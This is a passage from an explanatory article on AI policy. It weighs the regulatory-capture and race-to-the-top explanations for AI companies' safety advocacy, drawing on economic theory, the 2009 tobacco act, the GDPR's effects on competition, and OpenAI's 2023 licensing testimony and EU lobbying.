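# AI companies' safety advocacy toward governments and the accusation of regulatory capture

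## Two explanations of why a company asks to be regulated

Since 2023, several companies that build advanced AI have warned governments that it could cause grave harm and have asked for laws to govern it. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has pressed hardest. Businesses more often resist regulation, and observers explain the request in two ways. Critics see an attempt at regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to serve the industry or company it should restrain. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, made that charge against Anthropic in October 2025. On this view, the warnings help bring about rules that big companies can comply with and small ones cannot. Defenders describe a race to the top, in which a company that adopts strong safety practices and succeeds commercially pushes its competitors, and eventually lawmakers, to adopt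 them too.

### Why an industry might want rules

Tobacco and data companies asked for regulation before AI companies did, and economists have had a theory of such requests for half a century. In 1971 George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry usually acquires its regulation, and that the rules then work mainly for its benefit. The state has the power to coerce, which no private firm has, and an industry can use that power to get a subsidy, keep out new competitors, hold down substitute products (as butter producers would like to do with margarine) or fix prices.

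Cash from the government attracts newcomers who take a share of it, so an industry may prefer another kind of help. Stigler's example was the American quota on oil imports, which cost the public $5 billion or more a year in higher prices. Refiners would have been just as pleased with $2.5 billion in cash, but they would have had to split it with every new refinery, so they preferred the quota. Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek a barrier to entry, which is a cost or rule that makes it hard for new or smaller companies to compete.

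Stigler's evidence was suggestive. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk carrier to start since the board's creation in 1938. Stigler also ran a regression on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing freight to trucks. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where the average rail haul was long (trucks competed poorly over long distances) and where the roads were good. Texas and Louisiana explicitly set a lower limit for trucks that competed with railroads. A truck could carry 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations and 14,000 if it served only one.

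None of this requires bribery. A voter who loses a few dollars to a bad rule has little reason to study it, while a firm that stands to gain millions has a strong one. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) restates the mechanism for readers of AI policy, noting that influence often works through superior expertise, people who move between government and business, and power over the agenda. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, though the idea has been associated with him ever since. He also claimed too much, which a fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists first among the article's weaknesses, with his line about industries acquiring their regulation as the main example.

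Stigler said less about why such rules so often come with a respectable public purpose. Bruce Yandle addressed this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), drawing on his experience reviewing proposed federal regulations in the 1970s. He had been surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose the costly ones, and that some feared he would succeed in getting rid of them. He illustrated this with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for such a law on moral grounds, while bootleggers support it because it shuts their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can state in public, the bootleggers get Sunday's customers, and the regulator gets a rule that is easy to administer.

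R Street, a free-market think tank, applies Yandle's parable of the bootleggers and Baptists to AI, with the AI safety movement as the Baptists. Anthropic fits the parable awkwardly because it would have to be both Baptist and bootlegger. Its researchers may sincerely believe their warnings while its sales team gains from the regulation. Yandle's mechanism works the same way whether or not the Baptists are sincere, so evidence of sincerity cannot refute the accusation of regulatory capture. Whether evidence of commercial gain is enough to prove it depends on the standard of proof.

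### What would count as proof

Most scholars have asked for too little, according to the editors of a large volume on the subject. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as regulation that an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone who alleges it owes the reader:

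- an account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to refute
- evidence that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's
- evidence that the industry intended the move, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

Showing that a firm had a motive or benefited from a rule does not meet this standard. A firm may benefit by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public well.

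Carpenter and Moss argue that some famous evidence falls short of the standard. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the federal railroad commission, because the commission would come to share the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since, but it is one man's forecast and not evidence of what the commission went on to do. In 1987 the economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas reported that workplace-safety and environmental rules fell harder on small firms and on Southern industries, and declared regulation "a predatory device". Carpenter and Moss consider this a vast inference from a correlation. Every rule makes somebody relatively richer, so a search for winners will always find some.

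Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the volume's closing chapter, use B for a rule's benefits, K for its costs, C for the value that capture destroys, and η for the smallest net benefit that makes a rule worth having. Capture is strong when B − K − C < η, and the public would then do better to scrap the rule or replace it wholesale. Capture is weak when B − K − C stays above η, because the public still gains from keeping the rule even though industry has distorted it. If a rule has benefits of 100, costs of 40 and a threshold of zero, capture can destroy up to 60 units of value before repeal becomes the better choice. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare.

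Stigler described firms acquiring regulation, and Carpenter and Moss add that firms can also get rid of it. They use the term corrosive capture for industry influence that weakens or removes regulation rather than turning it against rivals. A common method in the United States is preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for instance, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the institutions they supervised. Carpenter and Moss think corrosive capture is probably now considerably more common than pressure to expand regulation. A single bill can combine both kinds of capture by setting a federal standard that burdens small competitors and overriding stricter state laws.

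### Who pays for a safety rule

The suspicion about AI companies is mostly of the older kind, that they want rules that hurt others more than themselves. In the 1980s the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman studied what they called raising rivals' costs, in which a firm gains an advantage by supporting a measure that costs its competitors more than it costs the firm. Write a firm's profit as q(p − c), where q is its output, p the market price and c its average cost. If output stays the same, a new rule changes profit by q(Δp − Δc), so the firm gains whenever the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's average cost. The firm can gain even if it pays more in total than any rival.

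Suppose a law costs every AI developer $5 million a year in testing, paperwork and legal advice. That is 25% of revenue for a startup with $20 million in revenue, but 0.01% for a company with $50 billion. If enough small developers quit to raise prices by 0.1%, the large company earns an extra $50 million, or $45 million after compliance costs. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) lists this as one way AI oversight could fail, with large labs entrenched because nobody else can afford the heavy compliance costs.

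But the startup in this example has only 0.04% of the large company's revenue, so its departure alone would barely change the price. The large company profits only if the rule drives out many small firms or removes one that would have grown into a serious competitor. The second case is hard to observe because the competitor never appears.

Lawmakers can change the distribution by exempting small firms. The table shows the same $5 million with and without an exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

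| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | With the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% | 0 |
| $499 million | 1.0% | 0 |
| $501 million | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| $5 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The startup now pays nothing. The heaviest burden falls on the company just above the line, which gives up a hundred times the share of revenue that the giant does. Crossing the line also lowers that company's profit at first. With a profit margin of 10%, growing from $499 million to $501 million in revenue brings in $200,000 of profit but triggers a $5 million bill, and revenue must reach about $550 million before the company is back where it started. The exemption therefore moves the barrier and makes it much lower, since a firm with half a billion dollars in sales can probably survive a 1% charge, while the startup might not have survived one of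 25%.

AI laws often set thresholds by computation as well as by money. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, and a statute may apply to models whose training took more than, say, 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The computation threshold is meant to identify frontier models, those among the most capable at a given time. A company large enough, by computation, revenue or spending, to fall under a given law is a covered developer. The choice of measure affects which companies must pay to comply. A computation test alone would cover a young company that had raised billions from investors, trained an enormous model and sold almost nothing. Its compliance costs might be very large relative to its revenue, but they would be small relative to the cost of the training run.

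### The race to the top, link by link

Defenders of the companies explain the same laws as the last step in the spread of a safety practice. One company adopts the practice, rivals copy it, and a law then makes it compulsory, which binds the companies that lagged. The practice might be a safety framework, a published document in which a company explains how it tests its models for severe risks and what it does about them.

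Each link depends on certain conditions. The pioneer must be able to pay for the practice and still sell models that people want, since nobody copies a failing competitor. Rivals will follow only if customers, employees or the press reward them for it, and only if outsiders can see what the practice involves. Even then, they may copy the document without doing the testing. Legislators must see the spread of the practice as evidence that a legal duty is feasible, and they must choose a practice that reduces risk, which a widespread one may not do. Finally, the law must cover the companies that haven't adopted the practice, and someone must enforce it.

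*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) is relevant to that last link. In its mathematical model, a provider supplies an AI system that other firms adapt, and both sides decide how much to invest in safety. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the adapted models. If the minimum is low enough, nobody's investment changes. A higher minimum can make the provider invest more, but an overly strict one might force it out of the market. The model assumes perfect enforcement, so its results apply to a regulator that is better equipped than most.

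A law that copies what every company already does would therefore add little, apart from stopping companies from backsliding when competition tightens. A law modelled on the leader alone would do more, by making the laggards spend money that the leader has already spent. Defenders and critics agree on this effect but dispute whether the practice is worth its cost to the public, and whether the leader would have asked for the law if it were not already complying.

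### Where the two theories part

Because motive and effect are separate questions, both theories can be true of one company. Its founders may fear what they are building, and the rule they ask for may both make the world safer and reduce competition. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts two cases of this kind from the economist Sam Peltzman. American drug makers must prove that a new medicine is safe and effective. This requirement may well be good for health on balance, but established firms can meet it far more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their administrative costs led many smaller banks to leave the business. Conversely, officials could write a rule wholly to serve an industry and still leave the public better off than without it, which Carpenter and Moss's definitions would class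 as weak capture.

Each theory does lead one to expect different conduct, although the differences are less clean than either camp suggests.

An exemption for small firms is weak evidence of why a company asked to be regulated. A company that wants a barrier to entry should resist such exemptions, and one that wants to bind its laggard peers should welcome them, but a legislature may insist on sparing startups whatever the sponsor wants. Stigler observed that small firms do well in politics even when their industry is getting its way. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest 3.8%. The exemption's cutoff relative to the sponsor's nearest challengers is better evidence, as is whether the sponsor proposed the exemption or merely tolerated it.

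If a rule shelters large incumbents, other large incumbents should welcome it and small firms should fight it. Opposition from a company as rich as the sponsor therefore counts against the simple version of the capture explanation, since that company can pay the $5 million just as easily. It fits a race to the top, in which companies that lag on safety object. But a more careful critic could reply that a company that already meets a standard can gain from imposing it on equals as well as on startups. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a cotton-dust standard once they had complied with it, presumably because the cost of compliance now deterred newcomers. The opponents' complaints also deserve some skepticism. *Reverse regulatory capture*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a tactic in which industry interests allege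 capture to defeat a regulation they dislike.

Costs are probably the best evidence of the three. Under the capture theory, a company should accept only burdens that weigh more heavily on others. If it asks for a law that matches its existing practice, Δc is close to zero and almost any rise in price will repay it, so the request shows little about its willingness to sacrifice. A request for something it does not yet do is better evidence, especially if the rule could delay its own products. One example is a duty to submit models to an independent evaluator (an outside body that tests a company's models or reviews its risk assessments) with the power to hold up a release. If a company campaigns for strict rules in public while its lobbyists work to soften the text, corrosive capture is the better description.

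### Metcalf's warning and the case against it

Thomas Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) sets out the critics' case at length. Metcalf grants that researchers, politicians and the public support safety regulation. But critics worry that powerful organisations will use the regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. Metcalf thinks AI safety has enormous potential for this because the technology is complex, the stakes are high and a few large firms hold much of the power. Captured rules could entrench those firms and shut out smaller developers, at the public's expense. Metcalf also finds the proposed safeguards inadequate.

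*Law Proofing the Future*, a law review article by Gregory Dickinson (2026), starts from similar premises but draws a more drastic conclusion. It argues that lawmakers should mostly leave AI to the existing general law of torts, contracts and crimes, because statutes aimed at a particular technology tend to entrench incumbents. Carpenter and Moss object to this step from finding capture to abandoning regulation. In their terms, capture is a reason to drop a rule only when it is strong, while weak capture is a reason to repair the rule.

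Metcalf's conditions show that capture could easily happen, but not that it has. Complexity is also weaker evidence of capture than it seems. Moss and Carpenter summarise work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty on regulators who need specialised information that only the industry has. These regulators may appear to favour the industry even while they pursue the public interest, and the result can still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation.

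The most serious challenge to Metcalf's paper comes from older evidence about how industry influence is likely to affect regulation. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* reports interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy, who mainly feared that this influence would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen of them named agenda-setting as a channel of influence and 13 named advocacy. These are the opinions of a small group, and the fear about skewed goals leaves room for Metcalf's scenario, in which safety crowds out competition. Still, most of the interview evidence points toward corrosive capture, as does Moss and Carpenter's reading of other industries.

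Later work has added examples without settling the question. AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* sorted 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025, including the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and found 249 instances that fit patterns of corporate capture. The count shows how widespread the reported influence is, but not what a company intended in each case or whether policy changed as a result. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, written during the British government's AI safety summit in 2023, had already observed that some challengers to the biggest firms were also asking for government intervention, which would be odd if the rules could only hurt them.

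How a legislature should respond depends on which explanation is right. If large companies are using safety rules to shut out small ones, a legislature can help by exempting the small ones or dropping the rules. If companies are mostly trying to avoid regulation, dropping the rules gives them what they want.

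## What happened when tobacco and data companies were regulated

Two laws from outside AI show how regulation can affect competition. The largest American cigarette company campaigned for the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, and its rivals said the law would protect its lead. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018, was not driven by any single company, but economists have found signs that it helped the biggest technology firms.

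### The "Marlboro Monopoly Act"

Philip Morris spent the late 1990s fighting regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2000 the Supreme Court agreed with the industry that Congress had never given the agency authority over tobacco. That same year, the company began asking for FDA regulation. In an open letter to legislators, Philip Morris said it wanted greater stability and predictability, and conceded that others in the industry vigorously opposed FDA regulation.

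*Thank You for Regulating* (Barker, 2009) reports that Philip Morris representatives met congressional staff, helped to write legislation and lobbied for it. They criticised two early bills in public but rallied support for them in private, so that the company wouldn't appear to be dictating terms. When a draft in 2000 failed to shield the company from damages under state law, its chief lobbyist told staff that the company would do everything in its power to kill the bill. The act that eventually passed came out of long negotiations in which, according to the Congressional Research Service, lawmakers tried to balance the interests of Philip Morris and public health groups.

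Philip Morris, which had about half the American market, was the only major cigarette maker to support the bill. Its competitor Lorillard called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", CBS News reported.

The first was the act's limits on advertising. It gave the FDA power to restrict tobacco marketing and put into effect rules on marketing to young people that the agency had issued in 1996. Marlboro smokers don't need advertisements to keep buying Marlboro, but a challenger needs some way to reach them. One rival complained to CSP Daily News, a trade publication, that the law would lock in "the huge market share of our largest competitor".

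The act also required FDA approval before a new tobacco product could go on sale. Products on the market by February 15, 2007 were exempt, as were some that companies introduced in the law's first 21 months. Established brands could therefore stay on sale while later ones needed approval. An analyst told Oneindia (2007) that Reynolds American, which made Camel, did not want to "be stuck at 10 per cent market share with Camel".

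About a thousand organisations backed the law anyway, and *Organizations Supporting the FDA Tobacco Legislation* lists the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and the American Lung Association among them. The law let the FDA order changes to cigarettes, including lower nicotine levels. It also banned many flavourings, required large picture warnings and let states restrict tobacco advertising again. Health groups had earlier rejected weaker bills. In *If Philip Morris is Serious About…*, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids attacked earlier bills that Philip Morris supported, because their loopholes would have made it hard to restrict marketing that reached children.

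Some tobacco researchers still thought the deal was bad. *Compromise or Capitulation* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) points out that the FDA may not ban cigarettes or reduce nicotine to zero, that the flavour ban exempts menthol, and that the act overrides state standards for the product itself. Before issuing a product standard, the agency must consider whether it is technically achievable and whether it would create demand for contraband, which gives companies grounds for years of lawsuits. The paper also describes a 1970 compromise that took cigarette advertising off television and radio. That compromise also ended the free anti-smoking messages that broadcasters had been obliged to carry in reply, which had affected consumers more than the advertisements did.

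Glantz and colleagues thought even a perfect law would have helped Philip Morris, the market leader, because it would tend to preserve the status quo. The company also had two other reasons to want a law, neither of which depended on harming a competitor. It had long been campaigning to restore its reputation, and in a 1998 legal paper it envisaged the government taking on the job of informing smokers about the risks, which might reduce the company's liability.

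Philip Morris did not gain a monopoly. It sold about half of America's cigarettes in 2009 and slightly less than half in the early 2020s. Reynolds bought Lorillard in 2015, which left fewer large companies, but the merger doesn't show that the law caused the consolidation. Philip Morris's steady share also fits its rivals' prediction that the law would freeze the market, and nobody knows how well Camel would have sold if Reynolds had been freer to advertise it.

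Smoking among American adults fell from about 21% in 2009 to under 12% in 2022, a faster decline than in the decade before the act. A large rise in the federal cigarette tax in 2009 and the spread of e-cigarettes probably account for some of the decline. The picture warnings can't have contributed, because companies kept them off the packets. A court struck down the first set in 2012, and according to *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*, litigation was still delaying the replacements in December 2022.

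This case of influence is much better documented than most by Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof. There is evidence of intent, of the company's role in drafting the law, and of clauses that served the company. The result still looks like weak capture, because repealing the law would leave the FDA without power over cigarettes and would probably leave the public worse off.

### Websites and their suppliers

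Nearly any firm that handles the personal data of people in the EU must comply with the GDPR, whether it is a developer working alone or Google, and wherever it is based. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

The best-known study of how the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, affected competition is *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022). It examines the outside companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics, video and other services. Software that appeared to be a user in France visited more than 27,000 popular websites and recorded which suppliers each site connected to, once just before the law took effect and 13 times between then and December 2018.

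They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Four firms with 25% each give an index of 2,500, and a monopoly gives 10,000. If every supplier loses the same proportion of its business, market shares and the index stay the same. The index rises only if the large suppliers lose proportionately less.

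| Change from just before the law | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers per website | −15% | about 0 |
| Concentration, all suppliers | +17% | +1% |
| Advertising suppliers per website | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration, advertising suppliers | +25% | +6% |

Websites dropped the small suppliers first. Sites that used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Among the suppliers other than Google and Facebook, concentration fell.

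The underlying numbers are less dramatic than these percentages. The index for advertising rose from 348 to 436, while American regulators at the time called a market highly concentrated only above 2,500. But Johnson and colleagues defined their markets broadly, and many sites use several suppliers at once, so the low index may make the industry look more competitive than it is. They also had no control group, because the law affected sites all over the world. They trust the one-week figures most, since the number of suppliers had been growing for years and later changes could have had other causes.

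In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) tracked more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after. Websites cut their connections to outside technology providers, with the largest cuts among less popular sites. Sites outside the law's reach made cuts too. Google lost business, but relatively less than other providers, so its market share grew.

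It is less clear whether the concentration lasted. The economist Alessandro Acquisti said at a 2025 conference that it appeared to be short-term, according to *Event “GDPR: What Economic Impact?”* (2025), a summary by CNIL, the French data protection authority. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found very little change in concentration between 2017 and 2020 among companies that track users inside mobile apps. Yang (2025), in *Data rule hanging over platform competition*, credits the GDPR with reducing concentration among social media companies from 2015 to 2020, although that period starts three years before the law took effect.

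The gain in privacy may have lasted longer than the gain in Google's share. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2024) compared 294 publishers, some subject to the law and some not, over 32 months. The number of trackers grew in both groups, but more slowly among publishers under the GDPR, which ended up with about four fewer each, or 14.79% fewer, than expected from the control group's growth. This helps to explain the rebound in the table, because the number of suppliers can return to its old level and still be lower than it would have been without the law. The law did most to curb trackers that collect and share personal data, and had little effect on advertising trackers.

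### The apps that never appeared

Studies of existing suppliers miss competitors that never start because of a rule. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tries to estimate that loss using quarterly records of 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019.

About 100,000 apps had been leaving Google Play each quarter before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in the second quarter of 2018. That quarter, 600,000 left, and about a third of all apps disappeared within a few quarters. Users may not have missed them much, since the apps that left accounted for only a few per cent of total usage.

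The 47.2% fall in new apps matters more. The new apps' share of usage fell by 45.3%, almost as much as their number, which suggests that developers cannot predict which apps will succeed, so halving the number of attempts roughly halves the number of successes. If developers could predict this, they would have abandoned only the hopeless apps, and usage of new apps would barely have changed. From this, Janßen and colleagues estimate that the law would eventually reduce the benefit users get from apps by 32%. The estimate leaves out the value of better privacy, and new apps did become somewhat less intrusive. Roughly 50% of those launched before the law requested at least one sensitive permission, compared with about 44% afterwards.

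Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) offered another explanation for the exits. Google was clearing outdated and low-quality apps from its store, which it had not done on that scale in the previous ten years. On one day in March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect, the store lost 116,654 apps. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no comparable drop.

Some of Janßen's evidence fits both explanations. In the year after the law, 42% of apps from EU developers left, as did between 38% and 50% of apps from six countries outside the EU. Janßen's team interprets this as evidence of the GDPR's global reach, but a worldwide purge by Google would produce the same pattern. Apps that requested sensitive data left at almost twice the rate of others, which could reflect either the privacy law or Google's removal of apps without a privacy policy.

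The fall in entry is harder to attribute to Google, because the number of new apps also halved in Apple's store. The study has no unaffected market for comparison, so other causes are possible. Still, the claim that the law reduced the number of new apps has better support than the claim that it drove out a third of existing ones.

Evidence from other parts of the economy also suggests that small firms bore more of the cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research which found that technology firms' profits fell by about 2.1% while their sales held up, and that the burden fell disproportionately on smaller firms. *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation (GDPR)* (Yun, 2024) reviewed 31 studies and found modest privacy gains, but also fewer startups and more concentration.

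### How a law can favour large firms without a lobbyist

Google could have gained from the GDPR without having wanted it. A website can share legal responsibility for a supplier's violation, so a cautious lawyer for the site prefers a well-known supplier with a large compliance department. Johnson's team found that concentration rose whether or not sites asked visitors for consent, which suggests that the rise came from the websites' decisions rather than their users'. Fixed compliance costs also weigh less on large firms, and a law that discourages data sharing does less harm to a company that collects plenty of its own data.

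Higher market concentration after a law passes is therefore poor evidence of regulatory capture, just as Philip Morris's support for the tobacco act is poor evidence that the act was bad for the public.

### What carries over to AI

The GDPR imposed costs on small firms partly because it covered them. Most proposals for frontier AI exempt small companies, so the 47% fall in new apps after the GDPR poorly predicts how such a law would affect AI startups. Any burden would fall on companies large enough to be covered but much smaller than the leaders.

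Exemptions have drawbacks too. At the French conference the economist Philippe Aghion, citing Jean Tirole, accepted that restrictions on data tend to favour large firms, but argued for helping small firms comply rather than exempting them. That makes sense for privacy, since a small app can leak a user's location as easily as a big one. It is less persuasive for frontier AI, where the laws mostly cover models that small companies cannot afford to train.

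An approval rule would also affect AI companies differently. Cigarette brands last for decades, so exempting existing products gave Marlboro lasting protection. AI companies replace their leading models within months, so the market leader would soon need approval for its next one. A slow approval process could hurt the leader most, unless regulators trusted it enough to approve its models faster than its rivals'.

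AI companies have a closer parallel in Philip Morris's interest in its reputation and legal liability. An AI company could also hope that government oversight will reassure customers or help it in court, and it could want a law for those reasons even if every competitor paid the same.

The caution of business customers may carry over most directly to AI, and exempting small companies would not remove it. A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers might prefer the one that has to publish a safety framework and report to a regulator. The exempt startup could then have to pay for similar tests and documents to win the contract.

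## OpenAI's call for licences in 2023 and what it asked for afterwards

OpenAI asked for regulation less than six months after launching ChatGPT, whereas Philip Morris fought regulation for years before supporting it. On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should set up an agency to license the most capable AI models. Senator Dick Durbin could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them", according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing.

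### The licence proposal

One senator asked the witnesses which rules they would write if they were king or queen for a day. Altman wanted:

- an agency that licenses any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away
- safety standards, with tests that a model has to pass before release, for instance on whether it can copy itself and escape
- audits by independent experts to check that the model meets the standards

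Altman gave no figure for the threshold. He said computation would be the easiest measure, though the number would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred to define the threshold by what a model can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He wanted licences to cover the far more powerful systems he expected on the way to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), not the models of 2023.

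He also said that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that it would be a mistake to write a rule that OpenAI could handle but a smaller firm couldn't. Startups and open-source developers would still have to follow some rules, he said, because a small model can also do great harm. Later that month OpenAI proposed that models below "a significant capability threshold" should need no licences or audits.

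Critics raised opposite objections to the proposal. Econlib, an economics blog, argued that licences would let OpenAI reduce the number of its competitors by government order instead of by improving its products. Jabberwocking, another blog, complained that the licensing requirement would not cover anything OpenAI was then selling. If so, nearly every startup at the time would have been exempt too, and the barrier to entry would have appeared later, when a challenger had to cross the threshold to catch up with the leaders.

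When Senator Cory Booker raised the concentration of the industry, Altman replied that only a small number of companies could build the leading models. He added that having fewer companies to watch had benefits, although consumers needed a choice. The argument for having fewer companies to watch is reasonable on safety grounds, but it also suits the companies that already build those models.

A witness and a senator both raised the danger of capture at the hearing. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who supported a new agency, warned of rules that achieve nothing except to "keep out the little players". Senator Josh Hawley said that industries usually capture the agencies that regulate them, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, opposed a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than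 the technology itself. IBM could easily have afforded a licence, so its opposition is some evidence against the simple version of the capture theory.

### The accusation of fearmongering

The investor Bill Gurley made the accusation in a talk that Fortune (2023) reported that September. He showed a headline about Altman's testimony and argued that the leading companies were spreading a negative message about open source because it was their biggest threat. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had provided some evidence for this. He had called it unwise to publish powerful models, but Fortune also quotes him as saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". Sutskever was explaining why OpenAI kept its own work secret, which is different from asking the government to restrict other people's, but he confirmed that the company had commercial reasons to prefer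 closed models.

In late October Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and once taught Altman, extended the accusation. TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* quotes Ng as saying that some large companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were therefore creating fear of human extinction. Lobbyists, he said, could use that fear to argue for laws that would damage open source. He was referring to licensing laws, which he expected to stifle innovation, according to Best of AI's *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are lying about the risks* (2023). He did not oppose all regulation, only the direction it was taking.

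Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote on X that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", as Futurism reported. He argued mainly that if warnings of catastrophe led governments to regulate open-source AI out of existence, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control the AI platforms, and through them what people read and watch. That would happen whether or not the people giving the warnings were sincere. LeCun told the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had no AI products to protect, that they were giving ammunition to the lobbyists.

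Hassabis denied seeking regulatory capture. NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim* reports that he listed three kinds of risk: present harms such as misinformation, misuse by bad actors, and the longer-term difficulty of controlling very capable systems. He argued that governments should start discussing the last of these early, rather than waiting until something dangerous is imminent. This is a good reason for him to speak up, but it doesn't rebut LeCun's prediction that a few companies would end up in control.

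Altman had already partly answered LeCun's objection in his testimony, since his plan would have made open models below the threshold follow some rules but not require a licence. Above the threshold, LeCun had a stronger case. An agency can withdraw a licence from a company that runs a model on its own computers, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a cautious agency might never license an open one. Meta, LeCun's employer, had more to lose from this than any startup, because it was publishing its Llama models and could afford to train much larger ones. It therefore had a commercial interest in his argument, just as OpenAI had in Altman's. The dispute was partly between large companies. Fortune reported in December that the three companies LeCun had accused belonged to an industry group with Microsoft, while Meta and IBM were on the other side.

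None of the accusers showed that OpenAI had influenced any rule in its favour. Documents from Brussels came closer to showing this, although OpenAI wanted lighter regulation there.

### What OpenAI wanted in Brussels

The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and puts heavy duties on the "high-risk" ones, including traceability and human oversight. Perrigo (2023) used freedom-of-information requests to obtain records of OpenAI's contacts with officials for the TIME investigation *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. Three OpenAI employees met the European Commission in June 2022, and that September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper on the draft law.

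OpenAI's main concern was that the EU would treat all its general-purpose systems, such as GPT-3, as high-risk by default. It argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, though people could put it to high-risk uses. It also wanted officials to:

- drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text or images could pass for authentic human work
- let companies update a system quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment first
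- exempt some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a person to review

The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 gave OpenAI much of this. It did not classify general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, omitted the amendment, and exempted systems that merely assist human decisions. Providers of "foundation models", a new category that OpenAI supported, had a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training material. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group.

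The text that TIME called final was Parliament's position for a last round of negotiations. The law the EU adopted in 2024 also keeps general-purpose models out of the high-risk category by default, and it exempts systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks in areas such as hiring and education. But it is tougher on the largest models than OpenAI's white paper would suggest. Developers must evaluate models that pose systemic risk, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 FLOP. This threshold resembles the one Altman described to the Senate, but the law does not require a licence for models above it.

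It is unclear how much OpenAI influenced the result. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for the same change, and officials may have had their own reasons not to classify every chatbot alongside software that screens job applicants. OpenAI told TIME that it had commented at policymakers' request and still supported the law's goals.

The dates also weaken the charge of hypocrisy a little. OpenAI sent its white paper two months before it launched ChatGPT and eight months before Altman's testimony, so it may have changed its mind. But in May 2023, the month he testified, Altman told reporters in London that he had many criticisms of the AI Act and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He soon withdrew the threat.

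A desire to create barriers to entry explains this episode poorly. A high-risk label would have burdened every provider of general-purpose AI, including small ones with no compliance department, so a company that wanted to shut out startups would have had good reason not to oppose it.

### From licences to preemption

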